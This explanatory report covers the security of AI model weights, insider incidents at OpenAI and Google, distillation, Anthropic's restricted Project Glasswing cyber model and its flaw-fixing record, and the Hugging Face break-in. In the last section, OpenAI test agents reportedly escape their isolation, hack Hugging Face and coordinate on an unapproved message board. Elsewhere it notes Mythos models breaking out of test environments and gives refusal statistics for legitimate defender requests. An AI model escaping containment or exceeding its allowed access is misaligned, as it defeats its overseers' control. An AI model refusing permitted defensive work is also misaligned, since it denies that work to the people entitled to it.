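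They agreed much more about confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a processor works on it. Without it, the weights have to be readable on the machine that runs the model, even if the company encrypts them in storage. RAND considered it feasible in the near term but not ready for commercial use in mid-2024.

### What the highest level would cost

SL3 mostly requires a company to be careful and spend money, but SL4 and SL5 would change how the company works. Staff could not bring their own devices near the machines that hold the weights. The company would occasionally test employees' integrity, vet its investors, and put preventing leaks ahead of its other goals. At SL5 nobody would be alone with the weights, and executives and staff who handle sensitive material would get personal protection. The company would have to write its own software and build its own hardware,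 or buy them from an extremely reliable source.

Work would also become less convenient. If a serious fault interrupted the service, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network to find the cause. They would have no backup way to recover lost encryption keys, because a thief could use it too. A company that releases a new model every few months could fall behind a less careful competitor if its repairs and experiments took longer.

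RAND's experts disagreed especially strongly about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or impossible. A smaller group is easier to monitor, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice a developer misusing its own model.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". The main obstacle is that SL5 requires the weights to be kept offline, but customers use models over the internet. RAND exempted the copies that serve customers from this requirement, but said developers needed new hardware to protect them to the same standard. It expected some measures to take years and thought companies would probably need help from the national security community.

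Nobody knows how well the upper levels would work. Some of the experts believed the SL3 measures would already keep out every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The table is best read as an informed starting point, and RAND says it is neither a complete standard nor a test of compliance.

### OpenAI's claim and how an outsider could check it

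In October 2026, after finding a recording device in one of its offices, OpenAI said in a statement that its security programme "is designed to protect against a wide range of threat actors", from insiders to cybercriminals and nation states (CBS News, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*). The statement covers every class of attacker on RAND's scale, but it doesn't describe how well the programme works or specify which state operations the company expects to withstand. Protection against standard operations would correspond to SL4, and protection against top-priority ones to the level that RAND thought unattainable two years earlier.

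A developer's security claim would be more informative if it named a security level and the people who had tested it. RAND's SL2 requires outside reviews. SL3 requires a well-funded external team that can see the system's design and code and also tries attacks from the inside. SL4 requires repeated attempts to steal the weights. Developers have good reason to keep the details of their security from attackers, but an independent examiner could review them in confidence and publish only the verdict.

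### Three incidents at OpenAI and Google

Known incidents give some evidence of how well AI companies protect their secrets. In 2023 someone compromised OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how the company designed its AI systems, according to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*. Messages are much harder to guard than weights, because most employees need them every day. RAND chose to study weights partly because far fewer people have to read them than have to know a model's design.

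The best-documented case concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023. The 2025 indictment put the number at more than 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training models. Meanwhile, Ding was negotiating with one Chinese technology company, and he later founded another. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, a document he circulated for his company in November 2023 proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

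In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* presented the verdict as proof of theft for the benefit of the Chinese state. The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* explains that in August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding intended to benefit China's government or knew that he would. The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, more than the standard range of zero to six months.

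In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Ding did not take a model's weights, but his case is a fair test of protection against insiders because he had legitimate access to confidential material and copied it for about a year. RAND's SL3 calls for automatic detection of unusual activity around the weights, and similar monitoring of documents might have caught him earlier. His sentence came late, more than two and a half years after he left Google, and although it may deter other employees, it could not get the files back.

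On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a hidden audio recorder in a conference room where executives discussed research, products and business plans. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. He is charged with using, or attempting to use, a device to intercept oral communications, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. He has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

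Soon after the arrest, Attorney General Todd Blanche described the case as an attempt by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications and spoke of a serious threat to national security. Prosecutors alleged in court that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch*. But in November they told the judge they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. The judge released him on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'* reports.

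At the same hearing a prosecutor said that investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. His lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove unfounded. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence wants a delay.

OpenAI's investigators did well to find the recorder about two days after someone installed it, and to trace where it had come from using the company's own models. The preventive measures were weaker. Alfozan was not authorised to enter the room, which had no security camera when someone hid the device there. If the prosecutors are right that there were dozens of earlier recordings, the quick discovery is less impressive.

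None of these three incidents involved the theft of weights. RAND knew of one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked, and it cites Meta's first LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. There may be so few known cases because developers guard their weights well, or because victims have not noticed the thefts. Skilled state hackers often stay in a network for years before anyone finds them. The three incidents do show that employees can get at valuable secrets, which matches the concern about insiders that RAND's experts shared.

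### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation copies a model using only the answers that ordinary accounts receive, without access to the weights file. The copier trains a new model on those answers, adjusting its weights to make it more likely to produce the same tokens. Some services also report the probability that the original model assigned to each token, which gives the copier more information per answer. Even a partial copy saves the copier much of the research that went into the original.

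The method works well when a developer applies it to its own models. DeepSeek used it to transfer reasoning ability from its large R1 model to smaller ones, as The Cipher Brief explains. Outsiders have a harder task because they must pay for the answers, avoid detection and work without the original model's internal data.

It is also hard to prove that a company has distilled a competitor's model. The Cipher Brief mentions claims that DeepSeek trained its V3 model on answers from ChatGPT, and the White House made a similar accusation about Kimi K3, which Moonshot denied. A developer can see a group of accounts behaving strangely, but it cannot see what customers do with the answers. Even a close resemblance between two models may be innocent, since the internet is full of text generated by popular models.

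RAND lists distillation among its 38 routes and, at SL3, recommends limiting how many requests one account can make. A copier can get around this by opening more accounts. Collecting ten million answers through 20,000 accounts, for example, takes only 500 requests from each, no more than many honest customers send. Checking customers' identities makes it harder to obtain that many accounts, but it also inconveniences everyone else. In 2024 the experts considered both AI-specific attacks and the defences against them highly uncertain.

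Other companies can reach the same ability through their own research, however well a developer guards the file. Open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber skills by only months, so someone who steals a closed model for hacking gains months at most over someone who waits for an open one. Expensive protection for the weights is therefore easiest to justify when a model is far ahead of anything the public can download. Stolen designs can shorten that lead even if the weights stay safe, and material like Ding's could help a competitor build the computers to train its own model.

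Securing the weights also does not stop an approved user from misusing a model. RAND left this problem out of its study because such a user does not need a copy of the weights. Refusals, monitoring and the power to close an account matter more against this kind of misuse than an isolated network does.

### Government help and its price

Outsiders cannot distil a model that only its developer can use, because they cannot collect its answers. To copy an unreleased model, they have to break in or recruit an insider. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, written before the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, argues that these internal models are the most important to protect because they are often ahead of the public versions and some of them help to build the next generation. A thief could distil a stolen internal model into smaller ones that are cheap to run, and so get around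 American controls on advanced chips.

The article contends that companies cannot defend such models alone, since they lack the government's intelligence about foreign hackers and its legal powers. It makes several proposals:

- Officials should learn what internal models can do, including those that developers never intend to release.
- Intelligence agencies should look for foreign operations against AI developers and warn the companies quickly, through classified channels where necessary.
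- Security agencies should publish voluntary guidelines and keep them up to date.
- The president should designate AI and advanced computing as critical infrastructure, with a lead agency to support the companies and a centre where they can share warnings.

Warnings and voluntary guidelines would take no control away from developers. Warnings would also give a company information it cannot get by itself, such as which foreign agency is preparing to attack it. The lead agency the article describes would take little control away, since it would coordinate and give technical help. Electricity companies already have a similar arrangement with the Department of Energy.

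Telling officials about unreleased models is a bigger concession. The government would know about a new capability before customers or competitors did, and might want to use the model, delay it or keep it from others. The article's reason for disclosure is that Chinese hackers might otherwise know more about American models than American leaders do. That is a reasonable worry, but disclosure would not make the weights any harder to steal.

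The incidents support a narrower case for help than the article makes. It cites the breach at OpenAI and the charges against Ding as reasons for concern about Chinese espionage, but Ding was an employee with legitimate access, and the court found too little evidence that he meant to help the Chinese government. Companies can take most precautions against such insiders themselves. In the recorder case, OpenAI found the device, identified a suspect and called the FBI. The FBI made an arrest without having any say over the company's models.

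Asianet Newsable reports that Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, nevertheless cited the OpenAI case as an example of how far people will go to overtake the United States, though he did not claim that a state was behind it. His group has set up committees on incident reporting, law enforcement and the protection of critical infrastructure, so some of what the article proposed may now be under way.

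The argument for government help is strongest at SL4 and SL5, where a developer needs hardware it cannot simply buy and people who have experience with foreign intelligence services. The drawbacks are also greatest at those levels. If the government provided secure buildings and vetted the staff, it would gain influence over who may work on a model. American security clearances generally go only to citizens, so a company might have to exclude many of its foreign researchers from its best work. Outside examiners might need clearances as well, which would make it harder for the public to learn whether the protection worked.

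State involvement would not guarantee security either, since intelligence agencies have lost their own hacking tools to leaks. RAND adds that developers will find it much harder to secure their weights in a country whose intelligence services operate against domestic organisations. A developer that relied on such services for building security, staff checks and warnings would find it hard to refuse if they later wanted the model.

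## Project Glasswing: a developer chooses who may use its model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the public. It judged the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under an arrangement it called Project Glasswing, Anthropic let only about 50 organisations use the model, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

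Anthropic was most worried about what Mythos Preview could do with a flaw after finding it. Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model could turn flaws into components of an attack and combine them into a complete attack. This ability was one of the main reasons for the limited release.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives three examples of flaws the model found, all of which maintainers had fixed before the announcement. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, and automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model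 combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine.

### Who got access, and on what terms

The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, examine finished programs without the source code, secure the devices on their networks, and run penetration tests, which are simulated attacks made with the system owner's permission.

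Anthropic promised partners up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices the full amount would buy four trillion tokens of input or 800 billion of output, though the credits presumably cost Anthropic less than their face value. The company also gave $4 million in cash to organisations that support open-source software, including $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. These donations were meant to help maintainers deal with the model's findings.

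On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. These requirements matter because an attacker who takes over a partner employee's account can use the model without stealing the weights.

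The same month, a US government order suspended two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Glasswing continued to grow. The computer maker Oxide (2026) announced on 28 July that it was joining.

In August, Anthropic's Claude Security product began scanning customers' code with Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Customers receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs but cannot give the model other instructions. According to SecurityWeek, the product was open to Claude's business customers and scanned only code they owned. Anthropic also committed another $35 million in credits to open-source security.

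On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on less capable models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers of access in the merged programme. Glasswing members moved into the highest, which has the fewest restrictions and covers tests of systems such as power grids and flight software. The lowest covers defensive work and is open to smaller security firms, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws. All three tiers include Mythos 5.1, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, so many organisations outside the original partnership could now apply to use a Mythos model.

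Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. The company said the model found more flaws and was less likely to break out of its test environment, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. At the end of that month, Anthropic was still holding some newer models back from general release until it had better filters against misuse, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches.

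### What the partners found

In a progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

The report singles out a few organisations:

- Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.
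- Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model.
- Cisco published a specification, the Foundry Security Spec, that helps other defenders build an evaluation system like its own. The report gives no count of the flaws Cisco found.

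Mozilla's result is the most informative because it counts flaws the company fixed. It doesn't show how much of the increase came from the better model and how much from a more thorough search. Anthropic chose which examples to include in its report, and it had an interest in presenting good results.

Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were serious. CNA reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because it had data from only some of the partners.

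That estimate is uncertain. The data came from 33 reports, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), and the organisations classified their findings in different ways. There were roughly 200 partners by June, so multiplying the reported figures by five or six would be reasonable if the partners that did not report had each found about as many flaws as those that did. But organisations with impressive results may have been more willing to report, and many of the others had joined only in June or July.

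### False alarms in open-source software

The evidence on open-source software is better, because Anthropic publishes a count for each stage of the process. Its dashboard of 2 November lists 37,966 candidates (Anthropic, 2026). *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a Claude model reports before anyone has checked it. The total includes findings by Mythos Preview and other Claude models, and nobody yet knows how many of the candidates are real flaws.

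Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and judged 6,009 of them, or 94.2%, to be real. This is a good result for a program that looks for flaws, but it overstates how useful the findings are. Anthropic counts a finding as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because the faulty code is hard to reach. The firms also prioritized the findings that looked most serious, so the rate may differ among the more than 31,000 candidates they had not reviewed.

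The model was less reliable at judging severity. By May, people had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious and found that 1,587 were real but only 1,094 were serious. So about three in ten of the real flaws were less dangerous than the model had estimated, which matters to a maintainer who has time to fix only the worst.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, had a much worse experience. In November he said that Anthropic had sent him 45 reports. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that he had made 34 of them public and assessed 25 of those, rejecting 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirming six as minor. One project cannot refute a rate measured over thousands of findings, and the curl reports came through a newer service in which maintainers do the checking themselves. But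 the two results together suggest that the expert review removes many bad reports, or that the firms and the maintainers disagree about what counts as a vulnerability.

### Why so few flaws are fixed

At the launch, Anthropic stated that over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. This was to be expected, since it had found many of them only weeks earlier. Later figures show how slowly maintainers made the repairs. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the number of flaws reported by 22 May, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gave the number patched.

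| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Patched, as a share of candidates | 0.4% | 1.7% |

In November, about 88% of the flaws that maintainers knew about were still unpatched. Among all candidates the share was still over 98%, but that figure is less useful because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them, and some of the candidates are not flaws.

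The partners' record looks similar. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that the October figures included more than 9,300 patches. If each patch fixed one flaw, the patches would have fixed about 7% of the 134,500 flaws in the survey and the open-source scans. The real share could be considerably higher, since one patch can fix several flaws and the partners did not all keep records the same way.

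VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, counted far fewer fixes. Its researcher Patrick Garrity found only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of its findings and called the result "a staggering failure". By this count, maintainers fixed just 15 more between September and November. The dashboard's 629 is probably closer to the truth, because Anthropic reveals a flaw's details in the ledger only after a waiting period. Anthropic acknowledges that even the dashboard may miss patches that maintainers release unannounced. VulnCheck also tracked 442 published vulnerabilities that it could attribute to Anthropic, about twice the number marked as fixed in the ledger.

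Even the figure of 629 may overstate what Glasswing achieved. In an earlier analysis, VulnCheck found several flaws that maintainers seem to have patched before Anthropic reported them. One of these flaws was in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. The security company AISLE had found it and supplied the fix well before Anthropic's report.

Most of the delay comes from human work. Someone must reproduce each suspected flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether anyone has already fixed it and write a report. The maintainer must then design a fix that does not break anything else. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

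In May Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. The average presumably covers only those 75, so it leaves out every flaw that was taking longer.

Owners who search their own code can fix flaws faster because they don't have to wait for a volunteer to change it. In three weeks, users of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own software with the help of Claude Opus 4.7, a model that anyone could pay to use. Some of the benefit Anthropic hoped for therefore did not require exclusive access to a better model.

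Anthropic could not check candidate flaws as fast as it found them, so it began passing the work to maintainers. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that, on 8 October, the company said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. It launched OSS Scanner, a service that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the findings themselves. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything at once.

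By 2 November the dashboard showed only 3,225 such direct reports. Anthropic explained that it had stopped counting many reports because they duplicated its other findings, along with some that it had withdrawn. Some maintainers had therefore probably spent time reading about the same flaw twice before Anthropic noticed.

### What a head start is worth

The value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose defenders know of 10,000 serious flaws and fix half of those remaining every three months. After *t* months, the number left is 10,000 × (1/2)^(*t*/3).

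If attackers get an equivalent model after four months, about 4,000 flaws are still open to them. After seven months it is about 2,000. These two dates match the estimated lag of open-weight models in cyber skills, and counting from the launch of Glasswing they would fall in August and November 2026. The result changes a lot with the repair rate:

| Time to fix half of the remaining flaws | Left after four months | Left after seven months |
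|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 1,600 | 400 |
| 3 months | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 6 months | 6,300 | 4,500 |
| 8.5 months | 7,200 | 5,700 |

The last row is a rough estimate of how fast open-source software gets patched. On 22 May, 1,499 reported flaws were waiting for a patch, and maintainers patched 532 more over the next five and a half months. At that rate, clearing half the list would take about eight and a half months if every patch fixed a flaw already on it. Some patches must have fixed flaws reported later, so the true pace was probably slower. However, uncounted patches and duplicate reports make the official figures look worse than they should.

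At that pace, a seven-month head start removes less than half of the danger. Repairing flaws at the three-month rate instead of the six-month rate leaves about 4,000 after four months, compared with 4,500 after seven months at the slower rate. In this example, faster repairs remove more flaws than three extra months of secrecy would, and they also help against flaws that defenders find in other ways.

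Wider access can speed up repairs, but the additional accounts can also make it easier for attackers to get access early. Suppose more partners cut the time needed to fix half of the flaws from three months to two. With the smaller group, 2,000 flaws remain after seven months. The larger group reaches the same number after about four months and three weeks. Admitting the larger group is an improvement only if attackers still lack the capability at that point.

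The calculation so far covers only flaws that defenders know about, but attackers can search for others. If an equivalent model could find 30,000 flaws and defenders had found 10,000 of them, attackers would have 22,000 available after seven months. These would include the 20,000 that defenders never found and the 2,000 that they had not fixed. If adding partners raised the number found to 20,000 and the repair rate stayed the same, the total available to attackers would fall to 14,000.

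That improvement depends on more people making repairs. If the same maintainers can fix only 8,000 flaws in seven months, finding twice as many still leaves attackers with 22,000. When more companies search and repair their own products, more flaws are found and more are fixed. But if those companies send reports to the same volunteers, they mostly lengthen the queue, though the reports may help the volunteers choose which flaws to fix first.

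A patch also protects only those who install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw is. Anthropic warned in April that Mythos Preview could turn known but not yet widely patched flaws into working attacks. An organisation that waits months to update its software may be in more danger after a patch is published than before.

Anthropic's head start over other developers was short. By May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Anthropic's model in AISI's tests, though attackers would still have had to get past its safeguards. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, and feared that some would release them without protection against misuse.

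### Smaller organisations and other countries

Anthropic largely used its own judgement to decide whose software would be searched first. It described its criteria in general terms, but an organisation left out could not check Anthropic's estimate that an attack on a competitor would affect more people. A product's owner usually makes such choices, but this one was unusual because Anthropic believed that organisations without the model might be exposed to serious attacks.

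Anthropic's choice made sense for the first few months. A flaw in Windows or Linux affects far more people than one in a local company's booking system, and a repair benefits everyone who uses the software, not only the partners. Starting with a small group also made misuse easier to notice. A public body might have chosen many of the same organisations but taken longer. Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent organisation, with members from business and government, might eventually be a better home for such work.

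These benefits reach smaller organisations only indirectly. A regional hospital benefits when it installs Microsoft's fix for a flaw, but nobody has used the model to search for flaws in the hospital's own programs, its settings or its smaller suppliers' products. Small security firms also have to compete with large ones such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which could try the model and develop services around it months earlier.

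Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. It then had about 200 partners, at most 0.2% of that number. Since October, many more have been able to apply through the lowest tier, and Anthropic aims to answer within days. Individual researchers still cannot apply for the tier that allows penetration tests, and the free public models will not do some of the work that approved users can request.

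Confidentiality terms in the partners' agreements at first limited how widely they could share their findings. According to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*, Anthropic relaxed these terms in May so that partners could warn other companies, governments and the public. Anthropic said the partners had originally asked for the terms. The change adds little security risk if partners wait for a patch before they publish details, and it lets smaller organisations benefit from what larger ones learn.

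Other countries had to wait as well. The Dutch government raised concerns in May about the model's ability to build complete attacks by itself, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*, ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was reportedly due to get access but was still negotiating the terms in June. Even with partners in more than 15 countries, most governments had to rely on an American company to find flaws in the software their ministries and power stations used.

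The October reform gives the US government a larger role in these decisions, because it now reviews every new applicant for the highest tier together with Anthropic. Officials may recognise a front company that Anthropic would miss. But a European electricity company that wants to test its own grid with the fewest restrictions now needs to satisfy a foreign government, which might have its own reasons for wanting some grids to remain easy to attack.

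### Can outsiders check the danger?

The public has had to take on trust much of the case for restriction. The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He found the data in the May report strange and objected that Anthropic would not release the details.

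Some of this secrecy is justified because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. The industry usually waits 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Anthropic's ledger partly makes up for the secrecy. For each finding, the company publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. When it later publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text has not changed since the hash was published. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether the flaw is real or how serious it is.

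Some of the evidence comes from outside Anthropic, including AISI's tests of the model on simulated attacks. Maintainers of projects such as Linux, OpenSSL and Wireshark have also accepted and published some of the flaws it found. These results show that Mythos Preview was a capable tool, but they don't settle whether it was so far ahead of other models that it had to be withheld from the public.

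Garrity also counted how many of the flaws Anthropic had reported were used by attackers. He found two among the 442 he had tracked, and took this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. One of the two was a critical flaw in Ghost, a publishing platform, that let strangers read a website's database. The low number might mean that the flaws were not useful to attackers, but a successful head start would produce the same result, because defenders would have repaired the flaws before attackers knew about them. The count also leaves out the flaws that Anthropic has not reported, which attackers with an equivalent model would be most likely to find unpatched.

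Independent testers could answer more of these questions by running Mythos Preview and several public models on the same code with the same budget, then having experts judge the findings without knowing which model produced them. If the public models found most of the same serious flaws, withholding Mythos would add little security. If only Mythos could turn the flaws into complete attacks, Anthropic's caution would be better justified, even if Schneier is right about how well other models find flaws.

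### What the delay was worth to Anthropic

Withholding the model may also have been good for business. In its announcement, Anthropic told potential customers that it had built something too powerful to sell, and some observers suspected that the caution was partly marketing. The Decoder points out that the company warns of attacks by models like Mythos while selling a product, Claude Security, that protects against them. The partners, some of the world's largest software companies and a major bank, were also likely to become paying customers once their credits ran out.

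Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered this criticism in October. According to Tech Trenches, he wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is plausible, because a model is worth most while nobody else has an equally good one, and most companies could not buy Mythos then. But outsiders do not know how much Anthropic would have earned from a general release, or how much the publicity and early customers were worth. The company may also have lacked the safeguards needed for one.

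Tech Trenches raises the same problem about a more recent delay. On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, partly to protect its weights better. He also wanted Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Outsiders could not confirm the delay because they had not seen the original schedule. However, Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement would carry legal risks.

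The flaws in OpenBSD and Firefox are real whether or not Anthropic has a commercial motive. That motive would matter more for its later decisions, such as when to admit more users, when to raise prices and when the safeguards are good enough for a general release. Anthropic has a financial interest in each of these decisions and makes them alone, apart from the US government's part in reviewing the highest tier.

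## Verified access and the Hugging Face break-in: what defenders lose by renting a model

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were running with reduced safeguards and got past the controls that isolated them from the internet. Most of the activity came from an internal research model. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unapproved message board.

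The investigation that followed exposed a drawback of closed models that customers may not notice until an emergency. Safeguards that stop attackers can also stop people trying to understand an attack. OpenAI and Anthropic try to reduce this problem through verified access, which loosens safeguards for approved users.

### How Hugging Face investigated the attack

Safeguards on commercial models blocked the investigators, who then turned to an open-weight model on their own machines, according to theCUBE Research's analyst commentary *When Your Own Model Won't Defend You*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, confirms this. To analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, staff had to submit large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, which the commercial models they tried first rejected. They switched to GLM-5.2, from the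 Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the order of events, extract signs of the intrusion, work out which credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It reported that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. This compares AI with ordinary methods, so it does not show whether a closed model that carried out the same requests would have been faster or better.

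In a later report, the company identified the models that had refused as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. They "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The wording implies that they did some of it.

The refusals clearly slowed the response, but nobody has published by how much. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, wrote that the switch caused a delay. GLM-5.2 also left some questions unanswered. Rob Lee of the training organisation SANS reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it could not tell leftover test code from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence.

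Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, had opposed restrictions on them before the attack. He told Fortune that defenders cannot have "your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads or getting your account flagged" during an incident (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, went further and saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do. Hugging Face itself was milder, calling the episode "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to have a model of their own ready.

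### Why safeguards block defenders too

Defenders and attackers often need the same answer. Someone investigating a break-in asks what a piece of malicious code does, and a criminal who has bought the code might ask the same thing. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks GPT-5.5 for a working demonstration of how to exploit a published flaw. A defender could use the demonstration to check that a patch works, and an attacker could use it against anyone who hasn't installed the patch. With default safeguards, the service may flag the chat or offer something safer, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions.

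A user's explanation is not enough to decide whether a model should answer a request, because an attacker can claim to be a defender. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose judging the request by its technical content instead: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how harmful that attack could be, how technically complex the request is, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for such things. Hugging Face's requests would probably do well on this test, since explaining an attack that has already happened helps the victim a great deal and adds little to what the attacker knows. The exploit demonstration is harder to judge because it is useful to both attackers and defenders. Verified access is meant for such cases, where the developer has to know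 something about the user.

The best available measurement of how often models refuse defenders comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), which covers 2,390 requests from an authorised cyber-defence competition. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 291 of them, or 12.2%. A safety-focused model refused 19.5%, a frontier model 10.2% and an open-source model 6.6%.

At the overall rate, an investigator who made 20 requests would have about a 93% chance of at least one refusal, if refusals were independent. Refusals probably cluster around certain kinds of work, so some investigators would see many and others none. The study came out in March 2026, before Anthropic's Fable models, and a competition may differ from a real incident, so the study is a poor guide to the rate Hugging Face faced. It does show that the problem was not limited to one company.

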